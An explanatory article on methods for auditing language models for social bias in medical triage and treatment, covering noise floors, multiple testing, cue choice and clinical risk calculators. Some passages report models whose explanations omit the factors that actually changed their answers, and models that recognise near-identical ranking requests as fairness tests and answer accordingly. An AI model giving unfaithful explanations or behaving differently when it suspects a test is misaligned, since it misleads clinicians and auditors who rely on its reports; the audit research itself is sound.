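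A better test would treat fatigue as a separate factor. Researchers would write four versions of each case: an office worker and a manual worker, each with and without fatigue. Comparing the two workers without fatigue would show the effect of the job, if both worked the same hours.

### When one fact stands in for another

Zhang's main example of a proxy has a similar problem. The patient who comes by ambulance arrives "after experiencing delays in obtaining transportation", while the patient who comes by car recognized the symptoms promptly. The delay may therefore explain some of the extra urgency that GPT-4o-mini assigned to ambulance patients.

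If arriving by ambulance does itself make the model's rating more urgent, the resulting gap between racial groups depends on how often each group arrives that way. Suppose it makes the rating 0.2 levels more urgent, and that 50% of White patients and 40% of equally ill Black patients arrive by ambulance. The average gap between the groups is then 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 levels, equivalent to moving one patient in 50 by one level. A proxy can therefore have a large effect on some patients' ratings and still produce a small gap between groups. To measure the real gap, researchers could have the model rate the hospital's own records with the method of arrival shown and then hidden.

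A model can also infer one fact about a patient from another. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models social details from 958 French hospital notes and had them guess each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for uncertain. French job titles often reveal gender, so the researchers replaced "infirmière", a female nurse, with "infirmier/infirmière".

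Most of the models linked manual workers with men, with odds ratios from 1.36 to 17.64. They linked the French category of "employees", mainly office, shop and service staff, with women (1.58 to 7.97). The models also tended to predict that patients who smoked, drank or were retired were male, and that students were female. Nine volunteers did the same task on 100 of the notes. Five relied on similar stereotypes, while the other four mostly stayed neutral.

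Some of these guesses are reasonable, since many occupations do employ more men or more women, but a guess about gender could affect the medical answer. In Wong's headache case, all three models sent young men to the emergency room more often than young women. If a user with that headache mentions a job on a building site but not their sex, a model might give the advice it gives to men. Ngo and colleagues did not test whether this happens. Stating the patient's sex, as Zhang did, should make this less likely but may not prevent it, because Ngo and colleagues also show a model suggesting menstrual problems for a patient recorded as male.

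### Varying several factors at once

Testing factors separately misses interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. The simplest way to find an interaction is to test two factors in all four combinations. With Y for the average level, and the two digits showing whether the first and second factors are present (1) or absent (0):

Interaction = (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀)

The first bracket is the effect of the first factor when the second factor is present, and the second bracket is the effect of the first factor when the second factor is absent.

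Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, added every combination of two sexes and six racial groups to cases from the public dataset that Zhang used. Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, rated Asian women 0.453 levels more urgent than Asian men, but White women only 0.095 levels more urgent than White men. The difference between these gaps, 0.358 levels, is the interaction between sex and race. The average gap between the sexes across all six groups was 0.266 levels, which describes neither Asian nor White patients well. When the researchers had the model reason step by step, the gap nearly disappeared in both groups.

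Even two cues to the same attribute, such as a patient's stated sex and first name, can interact. When Young and Matthews changed both in their main test, Gemini gave the less urgent level to the woman more often than to the man. When they changed only the stated sex, it did so about as often for each. But the second test included patients such as a 59-year-old man called Keisha, and the mismatch may have affected the answers. They also ran this test through a different online service.

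Some studies collect the data needed for this analysis but don't run it. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested every combination of five patient factors but compared the factors only one at a time. Its 45,600 answers could show whether lacking insurance matters more for a patient with a low income, but the published comparisons don't test this.

Each extra factor doubles the number of combinations. Testing every combination of Zhang's 32 factors would take 2³² (about 4.3 billion) versions of each case. Social scientists avoid this with conjoint experiments, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes. The researchers give each invented person a random mix of attributes and estimate each attribute's effect across those mixes.

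Suppose researchers create 2,000 versions and include each factor at random in half of them. They can then compare about 1,000 versions with any given factor to about 1,000 without it. Estimates of interactions are less precise, because each of the four combinations of two factors appears only about 500 times. About 25 of the 496 possible pairs would also pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. The average version would contain 16 added lines, far more social detail than most triage notes have, so it would be better to include only a few randomly chosen factors in each version.

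If one factor is a mixture of several things, testing it in combination with other factors doesn't separate their effects. *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans* combines two names with two addresses, in Palo Alto and Indianola. The addresses differ in how rural they are, but also in distance to specialists, transport and probable insurance problems. The researchers therefore interpret the result as the combined effect of all these differences. The same caution applies to Wong's ZIP codes.

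### Taking facts out of a real record

Instead of adding suspected facts to a case, researchers can delete statements from a real record one at a time. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this:

Effect of a statement = P(correct diagnosis, full record) − P(correct diagnosis, record without the statement)

P is the probability the model assigns to the diagnosis. A flip occurs when the deletion makes another diagnosis the most likely one.

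Deleting details from a real patient's record can reveal a factor that nobody suspected. For example, researchers might find that the model's diagnosis changes when they remove the name of the clinic that referred the patient. Because the details all come from one real patient, the test also avoids implausible combinations, such as a toddler with a substance-use disorder. But it can only test what someone recorded, so it can't show how the model would treat a housed patient if he were homeless.

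Deletion also fails when a record contains the same information twice. Suppose a model recommends urgent care with a probability of 10% if nothing in the record suggests homelessness, and 30% if the record says "homeless", "sleeps in a shelter" or both. Deleting either phrase from a record that contains both leaves the probability at 30%, so each phrase appears to have no effect.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this by adding the facts in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. Whichever phrase comes first adds 20 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 10 points. In *ProMed* (2025), researchers planted irrelevant facts, such as the patient's zodiac sign, in 100 exam cases. Shapley values were better than scores for each fact on its own at ranking the relevant facts above the planted ones.

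However, calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation. A record with 20 facts has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible subsets, so researchers have to estimate the values from a sample of subsets. *llmSHAP* (2025) adds that the theory assumes a model always gives the same answer to the same input, but language models often don't.

Researchers can also remove or blur a whole category of facts. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* compares predictions made from hospital records at four levels of demographic detail. On one hospital's data, GPT-4's score stayed between 0.629 and 0.657, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that demographic detail added little to overall accuracy. But the score can stay stable even when the predictions for many individual patients change.

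### Comparing the effect with the explanation

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's explanations accurately describe which facts affected its answers. A second model, GPT-4o, listed the concepts in a question, such as the patient's vital signs, and rewrote the question to remove them one at a time. The model under test answered every version 50 times.

They define a concept's effect as the distance between the answers before and after the change. If p(y) is the original probability of answer y and p′(y) is its probability after the change:

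Concept effect = sum over all answers of p′(y) × ln[p′(y) ÷ p(y)]

If the answers stay the same, the effect is zero. If a model goes from choosing treatment X in 80% of runs and treatment Y in 20% to choosing each in 50%, the effect is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.22. When a concept has several possible new values, the researchers average the effects. They also pool information across similar concepts, because 50 answers give only a rough estimate.

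They then calculate how often the model's explanations cite each concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the measured effects, so a score of 1 means the explanations closely match the model's behaviour.

On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These scores are too uncertain to rank the models, since GPT-3.5's plausible range was 0.18 to 0.77 and Claude's was 0.01 to 0.59.

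In one question, the model has to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who has collapsed at cheerleading practice and is refusing fluids and food. Removing the description of her mental state on arrival, "alert and oriented", changed Claude's answers the most, with an effect of 0.32. Claude never cited her mental state in its explanations, but nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

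The patient's mental state is legitimate to consider, so its influence isn't bias. But a doctor who relied on the model's explanation would check the wrong evidence. If the hidden influence were a psychiatric history or a lack of insurance, the doctor could also miss it. On these questions, demographic details had little effect on the two GPT models, and their explanations rarely mentioned these details.

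The method measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so it can't show whether an answer shifted towards more care or less. GPT-4o also made some mistakes when it rewrote the questions. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are closely related, just as deletion fails with "homeless" and "sleeps in a shelter".

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for factors as well. A language model generates a list of factors that might affect the decisions, based on 30 examples. The program then writes paired versions of up to 2,500 inputs to test each factor, and corrects for the number of factors tested. It flags factors that consistently change the tested model's yes-or-no decisions but that the model cites in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

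In tests on job, loan and university applications, the program found known biases, such as those based on race and gender, but also effects of Spanish ability and formal writing. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

A medical version could suggest factors that no clinician had considered, but only if they appeared in the sample of records. It would also need a different filter, because the present program discards factors that the model mentions. For example, it would discard frequent visits as a factor if the model wrote that a frequent visitor was probably exaggerating.

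### Looking inside the model

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that a matched pair can show that a change in the text caused a different answer, but not why the model responded to it. Some researchers therefore examine the model's internal activity. A language model turns each piece of text it processes into thousands of numbers. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, converts these numbers into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *SAE-Audit* (2026) reports that such features match clinical concepts marked by experts far more often than the model's raw numbers do.

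Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, applied this method to two small Gemma models from Google reading hospital discharge summaries, and looked for the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White. The feature responded to "African American", as expected, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. A line about cocaine can therefore activate a feature linked to race even when the record doesn't give the patient's race. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race.

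The researchers then artificially increased the feature's activity and asked the models whether the patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Doing the same with features for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

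These increases are probably much larger than any effect in ordinary use, because Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength of the intervention partly by how many "yes" answers it produced. The experiment shows that the feature can affect the answer, but not how much it does when a model reads an unaltered note.

A feature can also be active without directly affecting the decision. In the triage task from *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), three medical features were active while a model read the case but inactive in all 60 cases just before it answered. The model may still have passed the information on in another form, but finding a feature for homelessness would not prove that homelessness influenced the rating.

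Switching features off gives a more direct test. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients who abused cocaine, 88% of them were Black. Switching off the race feature reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. But on five tests that were more realistic, such as deciding on pain treatment, switching off all the race features they had identified hardly changed the answers. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap between Black and White patients in four of the five.

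Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in longer notes, information about race may be spread across many clinical features, so removing it could also remove facts the model needs. For an audit, the feature is more useful as a clue about what to test next. For example, a link between race and cocaine use gives researchers a reason to write matched notes with and without cocaine use and check whether the model recommends different treatment.

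## How can a real effect be told from noise or from a flaw in the test?

A language model can change its answer about a patient even when the prompt stays the same. To show that a patient factor has an effect, researchers have to measure this noise and find a change larger than it. They also have to check that the change comes from the factor and not from the cue used to signal it, the order of the patients or the choice of cases.

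### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model gives ESI level 2 a 60% probability and level 3 a 40% probability, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

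A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but the answer can still vary between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. If a computer kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would leave it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that these rounding differences can change the chosen token when the top probabilities are close.

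A server processes several people's requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how a change in the batch's size can lead the software to add numbers in a different order. A patient could therefore get a different answer because the server was busier.

### Measuring the noise floor

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often this happens in medical decisions. They ran a model ten times on each of 16 invented cases, changing nothing between runs. In every run the model rated the urgency, ordered tests, saw the results, decided on admission and treatment, and completed the record. The researchers then looked at six yes-or-no decisions.

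Ten runs of each case make 45 pairs, so 16 cases and six decisions give 4,320 comparisons. The two runs in a pair disagreed in 374 of these, a noise floor of 8.7%. The researchers repeated the test with five other models, running one of them only six times per case. The table gives the percentage of pairs that disagreed.

| Decision | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 4B | Phi-3 Mini |
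|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Give any opioid | 2.5 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 11.1 |
| Refer the patient | 7.5 | 3.7 | 33.1 | 0 | 0 | 44.4 |
| Rate as ESI 1 or 2 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 43.9 | 26.5 | 0 | 31.0 |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2 | 4.2 | 22.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 31.2 |
| Advise caution with controlled drugs | 17.9 | 20.0 | 14.9 | 14.7 | 10.4 | 18.1 |
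| All six | 8.7 | 6.7 | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 23.7 |

The same flip rate can therefore mean different things for different models. If a line about housing changed the urgency rating in 20% of cases, that would be strong evidence of an effect in Qwen3 4B, which never changed this rating by itself, but unremarkable in Llama 3.1 8B, whose ratings are nearly as unstable as coin tosses. Model size did not predict stability, since the two smallest models had the lowest and highest floors.

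With only 16 cases, the figures for single decisions are rough. The floor for controlled drugs may also reflect a vague question, because the researchers gave the models no criteria for when caution was appropriate.

Most decisions were stable. Haiku gave the same answer in all ten runs for 75 of its 96 combinations of case and decision, so its noise came from the other 21. A patient factor could also change these borderline decisions most easily, so noise and bias are hard to separate in the decisions where bias is most likely.

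Setting the temperature to 0 removed the noise in three of the four models that ran on the researchers' own computer and reduced it from 23.8% to 2.7% in the fourth, Phi-3 Mini. In a model hosted by an outside company, it reduced the noise from 10.0% to 2.4%. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of Haiku's noise. A hospital that uses a model at its normal temperature, one run at a time, still needs to know the noise level for that setting.

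### Apparent biases that are no larger than the noise

In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues changed the patient's description in four cases and counted how many of the 24 decisions changed.

| New description | Decisions changed (of 24) |
|---|---|
| None, same prompt again | 5 |
| Black woman on Medicaid | 6 |
| White man with limited English | 4 |
| Black man with private insurance | 3 |
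| Irrelevant detail (eye colour) | 2 |
| White woman with private insurance | 1 |
| White man on Medicaid | 0 |

Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed a quarter of the model's decisions, but repeating the prompt changed almost as many. All the other descriptions changed fewer decisions than the repeat did. Without the first row, which shows the repeat, a reader could conclude that the model treats Black women on Medicaid differently in a quarter of decisions.

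Four cases are too few to detect bias in the model or rule it out. The baseline was also flawed, because the researchers reworded one step of the prompt for the reference patient only, after the model had refused the original wording. That rewording may have caused some of the five changes.

Rerunning a prompt also doesn't show how a model reacts to harmless edits. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested a model on 919 cases from medical exam questions, either swapping the patient's gender or paraphrasing one sentence. The two changes flipped answers at comparable rates, so much of the apparent effect of gender may have been a reaction to any change in the text. Aljohani and colleagues compared cases that had an added line with cases that had none, so their results are open to the same doubt. An audit of insurance needs both a plain rerun and a version with a neutral line of similar length.

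### How many runs are enough?

In an invented example, a model's answers differ in 12% of comparisons when one version says that the patient is homeless, and in 9% when both versions are identical. Whether the extra 3 points are real depends on the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured gap tends to fall from the true one. With n independent comparisons in each arm:

Standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ n + 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ n)

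With 200 comparisons per arm, the standard error is about 3 points, as large as the gap. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. With 5,000 per arm, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points. The gap is then five times the standard error, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

But the comparisons have to be independent. Running 50 cases 100 times each provides less information than running 5,000 different cases, because the answers to one case resemble each other. Bellibatlu and colleagues first estimated Haiku's floor from only four cases and got 13.6%, while their later estimate was 8.7%.

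### A real effect can hide below the floor

A flip rate close to the noise floor doesn't show that a factor is harmless. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues give the relationship as:

Expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + (change in the probability of "yes")²

The flip rate rises by the square of the change in probability, so small changes barely affect it. If homelessness raises the probability of admission by 10 percentage points, the flip rate rises by only 1 point.

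Researchers can miss even a large effect if they measure the floor on only one version of the prompt. Suppose a model admits a patient in 50% of runs, so two runs disagree half of the time. When the prompt says that the patient is homeless, the model admits him in 90% of runs. A run of the first version and a run of the second will still disagree 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), so the flip rate equals the first version's floor even though the chance of admission has risen by 40 percentage points.

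Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at the direction of the changes. If a factor has no effect, about as many answers should change from "no" to "yes" as from "yes" to "no". A test of direction was simulated with one run per version of each case and a factor that raised the probability of "yes" by 10 percentage points in every case. It detected the effect 15% of the time with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. Several of the audits in earlier sections used 100 cases or fewer, although some of them ran each case many times.

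The test of direction fails when a factor has opposite effects in different patients. When the simulated factor raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test detected it only 5% of the time, even with 300 cases. Researchers have to run both versions of each case repeatedly to find such an effect.

### Thirty harmless factors and 1.5 false alarms

Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If they test 30 factors that have no effect, they should expect 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. An audit that tests the same 30 factors on nine models and four decisions makes 1,080 comparisons and should expect 54 false alarms.

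A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 30 factors has to pass a threshold of 0.17%. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can also miss real effects. A milder method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results a study reports as real. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and relaxes the threshold with each rank. With 30 tests, the strongest result has to pass 0.17% if it is the only one reported, but if the tenth strongest passes 1.7%, the study can report all ten.

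Readers can apply these corrections only if a study reports everything it tested. If a paper mentions only one significant factor, readers can't tell whether the study tested one factor or 30.

### A careful null result in pain care

In their November 2026 audit of pain treatment, Young and Matthews dealt with noise and multiple testing, and also examined how large an effect they could have missed. They began with four open models and six cases of acute pain, including a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a migraine. They varied the patient's sex and race (four races in all), which the prompt either stated or implied with a name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller.

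In a trial run, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. A copied rating can't show whether a model is biased, so Young and Matthews replaced the ratings with descriptions of the patient's behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding the injured leg.

Six cases were also too few for a reliable test across cases. Even if all six showed a difference between two groups in the same direction, chance would produce such agreement in either direction 2 times in 64 (3.1%). No result could therefore remain statistically significant after correction for the seven groups that Young and Matthews compared with White men. They added 50 cases written by a clinician and extended the audit to 24 configurations (models with particular settings) of 17 models. These included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the strongest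 commercial models of late 2026.

Of the 1,386 comparisons, 25 were significant at the 5% level, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. About 69 would be significant by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they weren't, because every group was compared with the same answers about White men. Changing the patient's race or sex typically altered an answer only half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt did.

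Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, so Young and Matthews also tested for equivalence. They calculated a plausible range for each difference and checked whether all of it lay within a margin too small to matter. On the clinician's cases, 237 of the 238 differences in pain ratings were within a quarter of a point, which is good evidence that race and sex hardly affected these ratings.

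The evidence on opioids is weaker. On the same cases, only 170 of the 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid were within 5 percentage points, and only 118 of the differences in how often it chose the high dose were. With the original six cases and four models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 points.

The cases also limited the opioid test. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the clinician's cases offered an opioid to White men at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly offer one more often to anyone else. The clinician always recommended offering the low dose, so the audit couldn't show whether a model withholds opioids from the right patients.

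The answers differed far more between models than between patients. For White men in the clinician's cases, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose 6% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 93% of the time. Race and sex changed this rate by less than 10 percentage points in every configuration. Running Gemma through an online service instead of as a compressed copy on a local computer raised its rate by 23 to 25 points, although the two setups differed in several ways. A hospital's choice of model and settings could matter more for these patients than their race or sex.

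Young and Matthews used short cases and a fixed answer format, and they did not test insurance, address, social history, dialect or stigmatizing language. Their null result is therefore no evidence that poverty or a psychiatric history would leave the answers unchanged. Jarrett and colleagues found harmful effects of psychiatric history in triage.

### Different cues for the same group

A test can also mislead because of the particular cue it uses, such as a name. In Young and Matthews's original six cases, Gemma gave patients called Greg Baker an average pain rating of 7.67, while the averages for the other 15 names ranged from 7.73 to 7.83. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the test, Gemma would have seemed to rate everyone else's pain higher, and the difference could have been reported as an effect of race. When the other names are compared with Todd Walsh, the other White man,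 the average difference is only 0.01 points. The low rating for Greg Baker may itself be chance.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to study the advice three models gave on health, salaries and legal questions. The prompts conveyed the user's race through a first name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement. Every cue except dialect was also used to convey gender.

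For both race and gender, two cues pointed clearly in opposite directions in eight of the nine combinations of model and topic. In 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, researchers who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about which group did better. The majority isn't necessarily right, but a conclusion that changes with the cue isn't a reliable finding about the group.

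Some cues barely signal the group. GPT-5.2 identified users as Black 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated that they were, but 9 to 36% of the time from a name and less than 2% from an earlier conversation. Cues also change the prompt in other ways, such as by making sentences longer or simpler. OLMo2 7B never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other models.

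Tonneau and colleagues did not test income or illness, but the same problem probably applies to both. A model may react to "low income" but miss the poverty that an address implies, as Wong's ZIP-code results suggest. An audit of poverty's effect on answers should therefore use several cues and report the results for each one separately. Researchers can also ask the model what it infers about the patient's income, to check whether a null result arose only because the model missed the cue.

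Cues for income and illness need even more care than cues for race, because different cues for the same attribute often describe different facts. People without insurance, for example, don't always have low incomes. A psychiatric diagnosis from ten years ago, a current antipsychotic prescription and a recent stay in a psychiatric hospital have different medical meanings. If a model responds differently to each, it may be right to do so, and an average across them would be hard to interpret.

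### Rating, ranking and the order of the list

The form of the question might also affect the result. An earlier test on requests for charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used names to signal race and sex.

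The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The order of the list did affect the rankings. In lists of four, the person listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average. The estimated effect of order was about twice the largest estimated effect of race or sex (0.094 standard deviations against 0.049), but the estimates are too imprecise to establish which effect is larger.

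Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to check whether their analysis could detect them. It measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. The analysis could therefore have missed a small bias in the triage rankings. An audit of income could use the same check before reporting that income has no effect.

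Rankings have a different problem when the cases are nearly identical. The models always ranked four applications equal when they differed only in the name or only in a hobby. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. They almost never described a request that way when it contained a single application or a list of applications of varying quality. A model given two patients who differ only in that one is homeless may likewise treat the request as a test and rank them equal. Researchers can avoid this by presenting the patients separately or by mixing them with others who are more or less ill.

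If the patients in a test differ in how ill they are, each version of the factor being tested has to appear equally often with the sicker patients. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, Black-sounding names happened to fall on weaker job applications, which produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 standard deviations, or about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. When they compared the names on the same applications, the penalty shrank to 0.01 standard deviations. In a test of psychiatric history, the same mistake could assign the diagnosis mostly to patients with mild symptoms, and a model that correctly rated them as less urgent would look biased.

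## When is it right for a patient's history or circumstances to change the answer?

A patient's history or circumstances should change the answer when they make a large enough difference to something the decision depends on. Doctors' heart-risk calculators already include poverty and psychiatric illness for this reason. Doctors often ignore such facts, which can harm patients.

### Four ways a fact can matter

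A fact about a patient can change how likely a disease is. If a patient has had a blood clot before, a newly swollen leg is more likely to be another clot, so it makes sense to scan the leg sooner.

A patient's history can change the risk of a treatment. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 400 mg of ibuprofen, which is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone whose kidneys work poorly or who takes the blood thinner warfarin. The US label for over-the-counter ibuprofen warns about kidney disease and blood thinners.

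A patient's circumstances should change the answer when they affect what the patient is able to carry out. *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013) describes a patient whose job makes it impossible to take a drug three times a day. A good plan would fit the patient's working day. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, has checked since 2013 whether doctors adapt care in this way. According to *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program*, patients record their visits, and doctors learn how often they asked about such circumstances and adapted the plan.

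Finally, patients want different things. One person with advanced cancer may choose a hard treatment for a few more months of life, while another prefers to spend their remaining time at home. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, counts patients' preferences, like clinical need, as a legitimate reason for care to differ.

A patient's preferences can be hard to tell from their circumstances, and Dutch specialists interviewed for *On paper it was a surgical success* (2026) had trouble doing so. In the 2013 study by Weiner and colleagues, patients declined preventive care, such as a colonoscopy or a vaccine, 44 times. In 25 of those cases, a circumstance relevant to the patient's care emerged. A man who refuses a colonoscopy may have nobody to drive him home. If a model treats his refusal as a preference, it will stop offering the test when it should suggest arranging a lift.

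### Deprivation in two heart-risk calculators

Heart-risk calculators provide the best-measured example of a social fact that changes the probability of disease. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) used the records of 7.89 million patients in England to predict who would develop heart disease or have a stroke within ten years. One input to QRISK3 is the Townsend score, a measure of material deprivation based on the patient's postcode.

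A deprivation score 5 points higher went with a 47% higher rate of heart disease and stroke among women and an 18% higher rate among men. These figures allow for age, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and other illnesses, so deprivation adds information that the rest of the record doesn't contain.

The figures apply at the average age in the study, about 43. Consider a woman of that age whose other risk factors give her a 7% risk over ten years. If she lived in an area that scored 5 points higher, her risk would be:

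1 − (1 − 0.07)^1.47 = 10.1%

That puts her above 10%, the level at which English guidelines class a patient as high-risk. A man whose risk started at 7% would reach only 8.2%, which is still below that level. The same social fact can therefore justify changing the decision for one patient but not for another.

QRISK3 also includes psychiatric illness. Severe mental illness raises the rate by 14% in women and 13% in men, and taking one of the newer antipsychotic drugs raises it by a further 29% in women and 15% in men. A man with both would have a rate about 30% higher than a man with neither (1.13 × 1.15 = 1.30). The calculator predicts future disease and can't identify the cause of today's chest pain, but a model that treats heart disease as less likely because a man has schizophrenia is still adjusting in the wrong direction.

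The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations give deprivation less weight. They leave out race and include deprivation only as an optional input, based on the patient's ZIP code. In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of deprivation for a 50-year-old with otherwise average values. Between the least and the most deprived tenth of areas, a woman's ten-year risk rises from 1.6% to 2.0% and a man's from 2.5% to 3.3%. US guidelines use a threshold of 7.5% for starting blood-pressure drugs, so deprivation alone would not change either patient's treatment. By comparison, the woman's risk ranges from 1.4% to 8.2% depending on her blood pressure.

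The estimate for deprivation is also less certain than the rest of the calculator. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* points out that the developers had deprivation data for only some participants. QRISK3's developers left out patients without a Townsend score, some of whom were homeless, so it can't show how homelessness affects the heart.

*Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores* argues that leaving deprivation out of these scores may widen the gap between rich and poor. If poorer people have more heart disease than their blood pressure and cholesterol would predict, a calculator that ignores poverty will underestimate their risk, and fewer of them will get treatment.

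A language model that reacts to a ZIP code differs from PREVENT, which gives deprivation a published weight based on measurements in real patients. That weight was measured only for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, so it can't be used to judge how urgently someone with a headache needs a doctor.

### How large does the effect have to be?

Suppose that a test is worth doing when the chance of disease is above 10%. A threshold like this comes from comparing the benefit of testing people who have the disease (B) with the harm of testing people who don't (H). If p is the chance of disease, testing is worthwhile when:

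p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H ÷ (B + H)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (9 + 1) = 10%. The table applies this to three invented groups of patients with the same symptoms, counting the harm of one unnecessary test as 1.

| Added fact | Chance of disease | Net benefit of testing 100 such patients | Test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5 × 9 − 95 × 1 = −50 | No |
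| A relevant medical history | 15% | 15 × 9 − 85 × 1 = +50 | Yes |
| A social factor | 6.5% | 6.5 × 9 − 93.5 × 1 = −35 | No |

Both facts make the disease more likely, but only the medical history justifies the test. A model that orders the test because of the social factor has changed its answer in the right direction but by too much. An audit that checks only the direction of the change would miss this error.

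The social factor could still justify a test for another patient. It multiplies risk by 1.3, so it raises an 8% risk to 10.4%, which is above the 10% threshold. It should change the decision only for patients whose risk without it is between 7.7% and 10%. If 6% of the cases in an audit fall in that range, an ideal model would change its decision in only those cases. If a model changes its decision in 30% of cases, most of those changes are unjustified, even though the factor is relevant.

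A patient's history can also move the threshold. Suppose the test is a scan that uses a dye, and kidney disease doubles the harm of having it. The threshold rises from 10% to 2 ÷ (9 + 2), or about 18%. A patient with a 15% chance of the disease being tested for should have the scan if their kidneys are healthy, but not if they have kidney disease. In a matched pair, a model that gave both correct answers would appear to be withholding a test from the sicker patient.

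### When doctors overlook circumstances

A model that always ignored patients' circumstances would make contextual errors, as doctors also do. A contextual error is a plan that is wrong for the patient because it doesn't account for some relevant part of the patient's life. For example, if a man's diabetes gets worse because he has dementia and forgets his pills, prescribing a stronger drug doesn't solve the problem.

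In *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010) measured how often this happens by sending actors to more than 100 doctors, who did not know which of their patients were actors. The actors made nearly 400 visits, using four scripts that each had versions with and without complications.

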